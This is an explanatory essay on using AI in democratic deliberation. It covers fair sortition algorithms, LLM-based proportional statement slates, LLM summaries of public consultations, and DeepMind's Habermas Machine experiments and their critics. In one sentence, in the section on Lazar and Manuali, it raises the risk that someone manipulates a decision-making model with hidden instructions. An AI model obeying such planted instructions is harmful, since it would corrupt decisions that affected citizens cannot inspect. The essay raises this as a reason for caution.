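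They expect members to lose almost nothing when software handles transcription, translation and scheduling, since taking minutes doesn't teach anyone to deliberate. Software that drafts a summary does some of the members' work, but this may be worthwhile if they then question and revise the draft. If software takes over the facilitation or interprets the discussion for the group, members lose the activity they came for. One facilitator told Chwalisz and colleagues that sorting ideas into themes is "the heart of the process". They apply the same standard to people, because a professional who does all the facilitating can leave a group no better able to run its own meetings.

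The evidence for these judgements is thin. Chwalisz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they lost it, but group discussion may work differently from short exercises. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that they are mostly reasoning about the likely effect of each tool, and that researchers still have to develop ways to measure these abilities. An organiser could start by having software sort the notes in a randomly chosen half of the groups while the rest sort theirs by hand. Months later, every group would get a new dispute to settle without software.

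The value of AI facilitation also depends on what it is compared with. Krakauer judges a tool by what it does to an ability that people already have, but many participants in a very large assembly would otherwise not have taken part in any. Suppose that an assembly with human facilitators improves 40 people's skills by ten points each on some test, and one with AI facilitators improves 4,000 people's by two points each. The totals are 400 and 8,000 points, so the AI version does more good overall even though each person learns less. But if it lowered each person's score by even one point, its larger size would increase the total harm.

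### Reasons to accept the result

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2025) argue that LLMs should be kept well out of formal decisions. They judge the tools by six democratic values: equality, authorisation of those who hold power, participation, conciliation between opposing interests, transformation of people's preferences, and collective intelligence. Their argument rests mainly on conciliation. People with conflicting interests can live together partly because the losers can see how they lost. After a vote of 60 to 40, the minority can ask for a recount. If an LLM makes the decision, they cannot inspect the procedure, a second run might give a different result, and somebody might have manipulated the model with hidden instructions.

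Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about the informal public sphere, where people talk, campaign and look for information. LLMs could moderate online discussions there, reorder social media feeds, and translate or simplify difficult texts. A resident who distrusts a chatbot's explanation of a housing plan can look for another explanation, but she cannot opt out of the plan. Lazar and Manuali admit that there is no sharp line between the formal and informal spheres. An advisory assembly has features of both, because its members vote but their proposals bind nobody.

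One compromise is to let an LLM write drafts and let people vote on them, much as parliaments vote into law bills that lobbyists drafted. But whoever prepares the options still has power, even if the vote is fair. Suppose 100 members are choosing between plans A, B and C. Thirty-five members prefer A to B and B to C, 33 prefer B to C and C to A, and 32 prefer C to A and A to B. In a vote between two plans, A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. Anyone who can choose which two plans reach the final vote can therefore choose the winner. A human chair has this power too. Members can limit it if they have the right to propose their own texts, which also makes an AI draft much less of a threat. But that right does not justify letting software announce the decision itself.

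Lazar and Manuali worry less about AI facilitators, but they doubt that the tools are needed, because they think people's unwillingness to spend time deliberating is a bigger obstacle than a lack of facilitators. Chwalisz and colleagues call the lack of facilitators a real bottleneck. Both could be right, depending on the scale. An organiser who needs eight facilitators can probably find them, while a plan for 100,000 participants would run short of both facilitators and volunteers. Lazar and Manuali also suspect that people compromise more readily face to face, which experiments could test.

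People on the losing side of a decision may also want to know that somebody listened to them. Lowry Pressly's *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* considers what people may lose and gain when machines become their partners in democratic deliberation. The title recalls a caller who keeps pressing zero to reach a person. It is not obvious why the caller should care about reaching one, since the machine might well give the better answer.

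Lafont argues that citizens owe reasons even to people they think are wrong, because they use the law to coerce one another. Scientists, by contrast, can disregard a view they disproved long ago. She gives the example of a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. If she wants him to obey because he agrees, she has to take his objections seriously. If she forbids a vegan diet instead, she may find as they argue that he is right. Arguing gives the son some power because his mother might have to change her mind. A tenant has no such power when a chatbot answers a complaint about a new housing rule, because the chatbot did not impose the rule and has no vote to change. Unless the complaint also reaches someone who does have a vote, the tenant gets an explanation, but nobody who could change the rule considers the objection.

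Hearings are hard to provide at scale. If each of Snohomish County's 870,000 residents had five minutes with one of its five councilmembers, each councilmember would spend 14,500 hours listening, or about seven years of full-time work. Officials already depend on staff and summaries, and software that brings a neglected complaint to their attention is better than a letter that nobody reads. But they may treat the chatbot's reply as a substitute for considering the complaint themselves.

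### If the tools worked perfectly

Better technology cannot meet these objections, but people can avoid them by using the tools for something else. A perfect AI mediator would strengthen Mouffe's objection wherever organisers had made agreement the goal, because it would be better at turning conflict into agreement. Lafont's objection would remain, since flawless software gives a minority no new reason to trust an assembly with binding powers. Even if AI delegates predicted everyone's views correctly, they would give nobody practice in deliberating. A chatbot that answered every complaint well would still have no vote that citizens could change by persuading it.

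The other objections depend on facts, such as whether assemblies draw people away from unions and parties, and whether governments come to rely on a few companies' models. Nobody yet knows which tools leave members less able to deliberate without them. Most of the case against AI translation and facilitation also depends on facts, so evidence could weaken or strengthen it. The complaint that losers cannot check how an LLM reached its result is partly factual too, because it depends on the method. Some ways of drawing lots and combining votes are simple enough for anyone to inspect, and mathematicians can prove what they guarantee.

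## What can be proved about selecting people and summarising views

Organisers of an assembly have to draw a panel from the people who volunteer, and choose a few statements that represent what many people have written. Mathematicians can state both problems exactly and prove that a method for solving them has a certain property, as long as the proof's assumptions hold in practice.

### A fair lottery from an uneven pool

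Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random, and the few who accept form a pool. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual response rate at 2 to 5 per cent. Graduates accept more often than other people, so organisers set quotas, upper and lower limits on how many members may have a given trait. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. A selection algorithm then draws a panel that meets every quota.

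Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection. Suppose 100 people volunteer, 90 with degrees and 10 without, and a panel of 20 must have ten of each because half the population has a degree. All ten volunteers without degrees are then certain to serve, while each of the 90 graduates has an 11 per cent chance of getting one of the other ten seats. Without the quota, everyone would have a 20 per cent chance, but the panel would include only two people without degrees on average.

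A bad algorithm can make the chances more unequal than they need to be. A program that always picked the same ten graduates would meet the quota and leave the other 80 with no chance. Older programs did something similar by accident. They added members one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later, without controlling the resulting chances. Flanigan and colleagues tested one widely used program on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, it gave some volunteers almost no chance, mainly people with several traits that were too common in the pool. When it drew 110 members from a pool of 1,727, the average chance was 6.4 per cent and the lowest was at most 0.03 per cent.

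Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, builds a set of panels that meet the quotas and gives each panel a probability. It chooses these probabilities to make the lowest chance any volunteer has as high as possible, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. It then draws one panel at random. Flanigan and colleagues proved that no other method using the same quotas can give the worst-off volunteer a better chance. In the example, every graduate would have a chance of exactly 11 per cent. In the pool of 1,727, the lowest chance rose to 2.6 per cent. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance was between 26 and 65 per cent of the chance everyone would have had without quotas.

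Volunteers can also check the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted LEXIMIN's probabilities into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew three digits from lottery machines. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that her chance of selection was 4.7 per cent. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, tested this kind of lottery on real pools and found that it could be fair and easy to observe. This kind of lottery meets Lazar and Manuali's test for formal decisions, because volunteers who are not selected can see how that happened.

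### What the lottery cannot repair

Suppose the organisers in the example had invited 5,000 people, half of them graduates. Then 90 of 2,500 graduates accepted, and 10 of 2,500 people without degrees. With the quota, an invited person from either group had the same overall chance of serving, 10 in 2,500. But the quota cannot correct for unrecorded differences between the ten people without degrees who accepted and the 2,490 who didn't. All ten serve without a lottery among them, so they have selected themselves. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) objects that quotas only "supposedly" compensate for an unrepresentative pool, which is right in this example. Paying members, or sending more invitations to people without degrees, would help more than a better algorithm.

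Quotas on single traits also don't guarantee that combinations of those traits are represented, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) pointed out. A panel of 20 with ten women and ten people under 35 could consist of ten young men and ten older women. An organiser can add a quota for young women, but this may lower the selection chance of the volunteer least likely to be chosen, and cannot raise it.

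Volunteers can also improve their chances by lying. If one graduate in the example claimed to have no degree, there would be 11 people for ten seats, and his chance of selection would rise from 11 to 91 per cent. With LEXIMIN, some volunteers can guarantee themselves a seat this way. Baharav and Flanigan (2024) try to remove this weakness in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*.

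Other researchers have studied the steps before and after the draw. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) covers how to choose which towns to invite people from, using data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. Some members drop out after the draw, as 11 of the 40 did in Snohomish County. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, give a method for choosing replacements in advance, while *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) looks for a panel that stays balanced if some members leave. Neither method would help in the example, because the pool has no spare people without a degree.

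### A slate that represents people in proportion

Suppose 12 residents are discussing whether to close a village school, and may send three statements to the council. Eight want to keep it open and four want to close it. The eight have written three versions of their view, each with eight votes, and the four have written one statement, with four votes. If the residents send the three most popular statements, none will represent the four who want to close the school. With 12 people and three statements, it seems fairer to give any four people who share a view a claim to one statement.

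Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a guarantee in *Generative Social Choice*. They also use an LLM to write the statements, so the choice is not limited to what participants wrote. Their process can publish statements that contradict each other, whereas the Habermas Machine uses a voting rule to choose one statement for the whole group. Much of Wichers's complaint about software that optimises for agreement therefore doesn't apply to their process.

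The guarantee applies to *n* people, each of whom has a rating for every possible statement, and a slate of *k* statements. The slate satisfies balanced justified representation if the organisers can match each person with one statement on it, with *n/k* people per statement (give or take rounding), without ignoring any large, like-minded group. A group is ignored if it has at least *n/k* members, all of them would rate the same possible statement at or above a certain level, and all of them rate their matched statements below that level.

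For the 12 residents, the process would work like this:

1. The LLM writes the statement that some four people would like best, judging each set of four by its least satisfied member.
2. The organisers match those four people with the statement and set them aside.
3. The LLM writes another statement for the people who remain, and the process repeats until everyone has a statement.

The result is two statements for keeping the school open and one for closing it. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process had ignored four people who would all rate some statement at 5 or more. In the round when it first set one of them aside, all four were still available, so the LLM could have written that statement. It wrote a different one only because the new statement did at least as well with the four people it was for. The person set aside therefore rates her statement at 5 or more, so the process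 did not ignore her group.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Three of the 12 residents would have no claim to a statement, however strongly they agreed. In a group of four, one satisfied member is enough to end the group's claim, because the other three are too few to have one. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that the balanced rule can also choose near-duplicates, as with the two statements for keeping the school open. Two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy an older version of the rule, which does not require equal matching, and the other five places on a slate of seven then have no check on proportion. Even so, when *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applied the older rule to online comments about campus protests, representation improved and the quality of the conversation did not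 suffer.

### What the proof assumes about the LLM

The proof assumes an LLM that can predict perfectly how any person would rate any statement, and can find the best statement that anyone could write. No LLM can do either. An LLM may also be unable to read about every participant at once. Fish and colleagues proved that if it can consider only an eighth of the participants at a time, the number of requests needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of participants.

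That worst case depends on very strange opinions, in which every small group has a favourite statement that nobody else likes. If opinions have more structure, the LLM can work from random samples and the guarantee holds with high probability. The sample then does not need to grow with the population, so in theory the method could serve a whole country. But the sample size required for the proof grows with the fourth power of the number of statements in the slate, so doubling that number would multiply the sample size by at least 16.

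A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), shows that the guarantee weakens gradually when the LLM makes mistakes. If the LLM's predictions are never wrong by more than one point, every large enough group has at least one member who rates their statement within two points of the level the whole group could have reached. If the statements the LLM finds attract only 80 per cent as many supporters as the best ones would, a group needs five members to have a claim when four would otherwise be enough. The paper also proves that no method can do much better with an LLM that makes errors of this size.

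The size of the errors has to be measured by experiment. Fish and colleagues found that when OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted ratings on a seven-point scale, it was wrong by 0.93 points on average. But the guarantee depends on the largest error, which could be much bigger than the average.

### Trying it on abortion

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion and rate some sample statements. Their process produced five statements from the answers. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but supported allowing it in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated the five statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the second 100 people, 84 felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally",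 and only one rated it below "well".

The rule added little to what the LLM could do alone. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five representative statements, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. They also looked for ignored groups by testing each slate against the statements on the other. The largest such group had five members for the researchers' slate and nine for GPT-4o's, well short of the 20 needed to break the guarantee. Abortion may be an easy case, because LLMs are trained on a great deal of argument about it, and a dispute over a village school would be a harder test.

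Boehmer and colleagues tested their extended process on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The process did better than four simpler methods, but an LLM supplied the ratings, so the people who wrote the texts never judged the results.

Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard for important decisions. Participants would rate one another's statements alongside the LLM's slate, and organisers would adopt the slate only if the ratings revealed no ignored group. This check covers only statements participants wrote, not every possible one. But it uses people's actual ratings, so anyone with the data could repeat it without trusting the LLM.

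### Testing ordinary summaries

Most summaries of public input have no such guarantee. Beth Simone Noveck, who is developing a course for public servants on consulting people with AI, proposes five standards for them in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026). A summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, and have a clear connection to a decision. Readers should be able to trace it to the evidence, and the people it represents should be able to contest it.

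LLMs have some trouble preserving disagreement. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs on summarising 3,000 opinions on ten questions. A smaller model, trained on people's judgements, scored the summaries. On a question about tariffs, people who thought most Americans disagreed with them got representation scores up to 0.08 lower than everyone else, on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst LLMs differed by 0.07. On an open question about how AI changes life, the minority's scores were only about 0.02 lower. Randomly chosen groups of a similar size showed almost no gap, so the size of the minority does not explain its lower scores. The scores are only a rough guide, because the smaller model's correlation with human judgements was about 0.48.

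The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, and these had lower scores too. Fewer than 10 per cent of people in the two minorities combined belonged to both. Many who felt alone in their opinion had written something common, while a person who linked tariffs to conversations about race did not consider that view unusual. An organiser who protects one kind of minority may therefore miss the other. The summaries also stopped improving once the LLMs had about 100 opinions to read, which is a problem for anyone hoping to summarise thousands at once.

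All 18 LLMs dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that coverage of minority opinions can improve when a model first works out how common each opinion is, though less reliably in small models.

### Canada's consultation on AI

In October 2025, the Canadian government asked the public about its AI strategy and received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. The innovation ministry used LLMs to sort and summarise the responses, and some of the LLMs' text went into the published report. According to BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the ministry said that human reviewers had "validated and refined" the analysis, but readers had little chance to check it. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* criticised the report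 for attributing views to respondents without making clear who, or how many, held them. Michael Geist (2026), a law professor, noted that the government had published its experts' reports in full but not the public's responses. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that outcomes must be clearly traceable to the deliberation, and the report did not meet that standard when it was published.

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) later compared raw responses on education and public trust with the six-sentence summary of each topic. Software turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and measured how close each response was to the nearest summary sentence. Mahajan counted a response as excluded if its closeness score was more than one standard deviation below the average, which applied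 to 16.9 per cent of responses on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. These totals are not very informative, because about 16 per cent of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that cutoff.

The share of people who counted as excluded varied widely with what they wrote. It was 79 per cent in a group of responses criticising educational technology and 88 per cent in one expressing distrust of technology and oversight, but zero among people who wrote about skills for the workforce. Rates also differed among critics. Fewer than 1 per cent of a group sceptical about AI in education counted as excluded, while half of a group calling for transparency and regulation did.

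Mahajan also found that about 80 per cent of the key phrases in the summaries came from the public, but only 13 to 18 per cent of the public's phrases survived. In the preprint, Mahajan calls this inconsistent with good-faith compression. That is too harsh, because each summary had 30 key phrases and the public's responses had more than 2,200, so most had to be left out. A change of meaning in the education summary is more troubling. According to the summary, respondents favoured critical thinking over narrow technical training, but the people whose responses came closest to this wanted the humanities to replace training focused on AI.

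The April preprint reported that the official summaries covered the public's views less well than randomly chosen responses. In a later version, whose abstract The Living Library reprints under the same title, Mahajan compared the summaries with random text of exactly the same length. The official summaries scored higher than the random text on average, although the strength of that result depended on the software used. Low coverage was still concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted oversight. Passages taken directly from responses covered the public's views better than the official summaries without being longer, so the gaps were partly avoidable. But there was no summary written entirely by people for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the AI contributed to the gaps.

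### Choices that come before the proof

Besides choosing which traits to balance, organisers have to decide how strict the quotas should be. In the example with 100 volunteers, a quota of eight to twelve people without degrees would let LEXIMIN seat eight of them. Graduates' chances would rise from 11 to 13 per cent, but the panel would look less like the population. Organisers can calculate the size of this trade-off, but they can't use mathematics to decide whether it is worth making.

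The length of a slate is a political choice too. If the 12 residents could send four statements, three people would be enough to claim one, so an organiser who chooses a shorter report also decides which minorities are too small to claim a statement. Ratings also depend on the question, so residents asked whether to close the school will produce a different slate from residents asked how the district should save $300,000.

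"Fair" has more than one exact meaning. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) presents a lottery that can give every valid panel the same chance, which leaves no room for improper reasons to influence the choice. LEXIMIN makes people's chances as equal as possible. These aims can conflict. Suppose a panel of two must have one woman and one man, one of them a graduate and the other not. The pool has one woman with a degree, one man without a degree, three women without degrees and three men with degrees. The first two can only be paired with each other, so they appear in just one of the ten valid panels. If every panel has the same chance, those two each have a 10 per cent chance and the other six each have 30 per cent. LEXIMIN would choose their panel a quarter of the time, giving all eight people a 25 per cent chance.

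Anyone can check both calculations, so they belong with the matters Arendt thought people could work out with certainty, but the choice between the two lotteries does not. If the eight volunteers voted on that choice and each wanted a seat, the less equal lottery would win six to two.

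## Experiments with an AI mediator that writes a group's statement

Google DeepMind has tested how people respond when software writes a statement on their behalf. It used the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator that Wichers accuses of settling what politics should leave open. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report experiments with 5,734 adults living in the UK. The method imitates caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept.

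### From five opinions to one statement

Most groups had five members and spent about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A full round went like this:

1. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion in private, of 65 words on average.
2. An LLM, which the researchers had trained on highly rated statements from earlier groups, drafted 16 possible group statements.
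3. A second model, called a reward model, used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The machine repeated steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members ranked these statements themselves, and the same rule picked one.
6. Each member wrote a critique of it, again in private.
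7. The machine drafted revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members ranked those too.
8. Each member chose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The number of drafts can vary, and the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues gives 32 as an example. With 16, the machine discards 15 drafts for every statement that members see, based only on predicted votes. According to the same paper, this simulated election did more than any other part of the machine to produce statements that people endorsed. The paper also says that the predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or express themselves poorly. One remedy it suggests is to let members see and correct their predicted rankings.

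### Three ways to count the same votes

Suppose five residents are discussing the village school, and the AI mediator has written three draft statements. Draft A would close the school this summer, B would keep it open for two years while the council looks for savings, and C would keep it open for good. Three residents rank the drafts A, B, C, and the other two rank them C, B, A.

The Schulze method compares the drafts in pairs, and a draft that beats every other wins. Here A wins because it beats both B and C by three votes to two. Sometimes every draft loses to another, as the three plans did in the earlier example of 100 members. The method then in effect ignores the narrowest victory, so plan A would have won in that example.

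But two of the five residents like A least. A rule that protected the worst-off member would pick B, because it is nobody's last choice. If four residents wanted A and only one wanted C, the rule would still pick B, allowing one person to overrule four.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a standard between these two. A group of people can block a draft if the share of drafts that they all prefer to it is larger than the share of people outside their group. In the first case, the two residents can block A, because they prefer two of the three drafts to it, or 67 per cent, and 60 per cent of the residents are outside their group. The other three can block C, which leaves B. In the second case, the lone dissenter also prefers 67 per cent of the drafts to A, but can't block it because 80 per cent of the residents are on the other side.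 The other four can block B and C, which leaves A.

| Rule | Three residents against two | Four residents against one |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze method | A | A |
| Protect the worst-off member | B | B |
| Proportional veto (Chooi and colleagues) | B | A |

The arithmetic in all of these cells is correct. The rules differ over how large a minority must be before the majority has to compromise, which is a political question.

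DeepMind chose the Schulze method because one LLM writes all 16 drafts, so many are nearly identical and could split the vote under a simpler rule. The method prevents this when voters treat the drafts as interchangeable. But in an example from Chooi and colleagues, an LLM writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and the insult wins because a slight majority prefers it. With the proportional veto, any group of more than 1 per cent of the people could block it. If the LLM instead wrote 99 insults and one neutral statement, a group would need more than 99 per cent of the people to block all the insults. Whoever chooses the LLM therefore also helps to decide how much power minorities have.

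Chooi and colleagues tested their standard on simulated people, with ChatGPT supplying both the statements and the preferences. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the standard. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) takes scenarios from DeepMind's dataset and scores each statement by how well it fits the member it suits least, but a language model calculates the fit. Both papers help in comparing rules, but they can't replace asking new groups of people what they think of the results.

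### The machine against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, DeepMind recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. It trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members then compared one statement from the machine with one from the mediator, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

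The machine's statements were longer than the human mediators', at about 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The raters saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, yet the paper's opening summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The closest support for this is that the raters thought human mediators were more likely to write their own opinions into the text.

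These mediators were amateurs and had no chance to revise their statements after hearing critiques, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. Nor does it compare the machine with the facilitators in Snohomish County, who left the writing to the members. The machine has a clearer advantage in speed, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

The evidence that critiques improve a statement is stronger. In three more sets of groups, totalling 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Members ranked the statements that used their critiques higher,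 so the content of the critiques mattered.

### How far opinions moved

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by an average of about eight points over a session. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such move in every five discussions, or one person in 25. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

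Participants' own accounts also suggest a modest effect. In 60 per cent of cases they said their view had not changed, and in 30 per cent that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet two-thirds of the time they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Perhaps some had found a better wording for a view they already held.

Another experiment tested whether people would move closer together simply by learning what the others thought. In it, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and division did not fall. The paper's summary describes them as directly exchanging views, but they could not reply to one another. The experiment therefore shows that the machine did better than silent reading, but not whether it would do better than a conversation.

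It is also unclear whether the effect depends on AI. When groups preferred the human mediator's statement, their opinions converged in a similar way, although this was an exploratory finding. A good common text may produce the effect whoever writes it, in which case AI's contribution is to make such texts easier to produce.

### Minorities before and after the critiques

About 77 per cent of the discussions in the three main sets began with some disagreement. The researchers used software to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statements. The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and its opinions had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statement and 36 per cent after the critiques.

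Members' opinions shifted, on balance, towards the majority, even as the wording of the statements shifted towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

One explanation is that dissenters who saw their concerns in the text became more willing to accept the rest of it. A less favourable one is that the majority conceded some wording but its position still prevailed. The experiments cannot distinguish these, because a statement's position on a line does not show whether it includes a dissenter's reason. Suppose a parent opposes closing the school because her son gets ill on buses. A revised statement that called closure "regrettable" would be closer to her end of the line even if it left out her son's illness.

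These are also averages. Chooi and colleagues object that minorities need a guarantee for every group, which an average can't provide. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that organisers can change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. They had used no special method to make the drafts diverse, so a minority could still have to choose between 16 versions of the majority's view.

### A representative sample

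Most participants came from an online research platform. To test the machine on a more typical group, DeepMind asked the Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. In April and May 2023 they considered nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. Endorsement was about as high as before, and participants again became less divided.

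Because every group had the same nine questions, the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of them. Support for trying to reduce the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The evidence was weaker for national pride, the minimum wage and net zero, and opinion on Brexit did not change.

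Tessler and colleagues suggest that deliberation helped shared views to emerge. But every group used the same AI mediator, so a slant in its statements could have pushed them all the same way, which is the danger of using one program with thousands of groups. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned towards "agree" moved further in that direction. The estimated effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A comparison between groups would also miss a slant that affected all of them about equally. Running the same questions with a different LLM, and with human mediators, would be a better test.

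### People who never meet

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, denies that these experiments involve deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he imagines people in separate pods making policy by talking only to the machine. He thinks democracy depends heavily on friction between people, because an angry or hurt reply can reveal the value behind an opinion. He also points out that nobody measured whether participants came to respect or understand the people they disagreed with.

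Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, counts only four times that the machine requires input from participants, two to write and two to evaluate. He compares this to a factory, where dividing up a complex job leaves each worker with a simple, repetitive task. In his view, participants supply material for the machine, which should instead be helping them argue.

Tessler and colleagues defend having participants write in private, arguing that people may be more candid when nobody will judge them, and that the loudest person can't dominate. In surveys after the sessions, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The 2026 paper concedes that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent, and says that researchers still have to find out whether a proposal can win lasting acceptance without them.

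The critics are right about the word, at least by DemocracyNext's definition, because the participants never listen to one another. The machine as tested is a way of drafting a text, but organisers could use it without keeping people apart. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator might edit the drafts before showing them to a group, whose members could then discuss them. The experiments don't show whether a draft would improve that discussion or only shorten it.

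Sætra also worries that people who think of software as neutral will examine its statements less critically. The participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. Researchers could test this by showing people the same statement, telling half of them that a machine wrote it and the other half that a person did.

### Agreement as the aim and the yardstick

DeepMind trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, and then judged it largely by whether they did. Endorsement is a fair test of whether the training worked, but it doesn't reliably show whether a statement is any good. All five residents might endorse "Every child in the village deserves a good education", which gives the council no help with the school. The outside raters found the statements in the experiments more informative than that, but Tessler and colleagues admit that pursuing endorsement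 in very large groups could produce short, bland ones.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes a measure that does not reward agreement. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies before and after a discussion. For each pair of people, researchers compare the similarity of their ratings with the similarity of their rankings. Two residents who weigh the considerations in opposite ways and rank the policies in opposite ways count as consistent, because they disagree about what to do for reasons that both could recognise. If they weigh everything differently but rank the policies alike, they count as inconsistent, because they have reached agreement without shared reasoning, which endorsement ratings can't reveal. Researchers have used this index on citizens' assemblies, so they could add it to a trial of the machine.

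Palomo Hernández argues that the design gives people no way to conclude that their positions are irreconcilable. That is too strong, because a group statement can record a disagreement. The 2026 paper gives the pattern "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and presents such a text as a starting point for a vote or negotiation. But an election always produces a winner, even when every voter dislikes every candidate. Organisers could guard against this by offering "no common statement" as an option in the members' own vote and publishing the ratings beside the text. Either would also partly meet agonists' demand that conflict stay visible.

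Palomo Hernández's complaint that the machine's definition of fairness is maximising average satisfaction is partly out of date. It fits a 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted levels of agreement. The 2024 machine uses rankings, which ignore how strongly people feel. If the three residents barely prefer A to B while the other two strongly oppose A, maximising satisfaction would favour B, but the Schulze method would still choose A. In this case, the earlier method he criticises would treat the minority better than the later one.

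### Who chose the questions?

An LLM generated 10,000 questions from 175 written by researchers. The researchers removed unsuitable ones, including any likely to provoke offensive comments, and about 5,500 distinct questions remained. Palomo Hernández objects that a political community should set its own agenda. He notes that the researchers' examples included whether horoscopes are good for people to read, while questions on regulating Big Tech were missing. Another example was about "further" increasing taxes on corporations, wording that implies they have already gone up.

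He concedes that writing the questions is not strictly part of the machine, which could work on any topic the participants chose. For the virtual assembly, the researchers also picked subjects that earlier participants had rated as highly important. But the filtering limits what the results can prove, because they come from questions that DeepMind judged safe enough to ask, and a real assembly may face a question that DeepMind would have excluded.

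### The use of Habermas's name

Tessler and colleagues say they named the Habermas Machine after Habermas because he thought agreement would emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández considers this a misreading and cites a 2022 article in which Habermas calls consensus "unattainable". On his reading, people who argue must be open to agreement, since otherwise they would only be trying to get their way. But a discussion that ends in disagreement has not failed, and any result remains open to challenge.

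DeepMind could answer this by changing the name or by treating statements as provisional, as in the 2026 paper, which describes them as proposals that people may reject. Habermas's requirement that people give way only to the better argument is a harder problem for DeepMind, because participants in these experiments never had to answer anyone's argument. Someone who changed her mind after reading a group statement may have been persuaded by a reason in it, or influenced by seeing what most of the group thought. Volpe, who also starts from Habermas, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

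### From five people to a thousand

DeepMind tested groups of no more than five, a size at which human mediators can compete. An LLM could take in 1,000 opinions at once, but people would find it hard to check the resulting statement against all of them. Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 online tables of ten, and the LLM would write a statement for each table. It would next combine the tables in clusters of ten, and then the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level.

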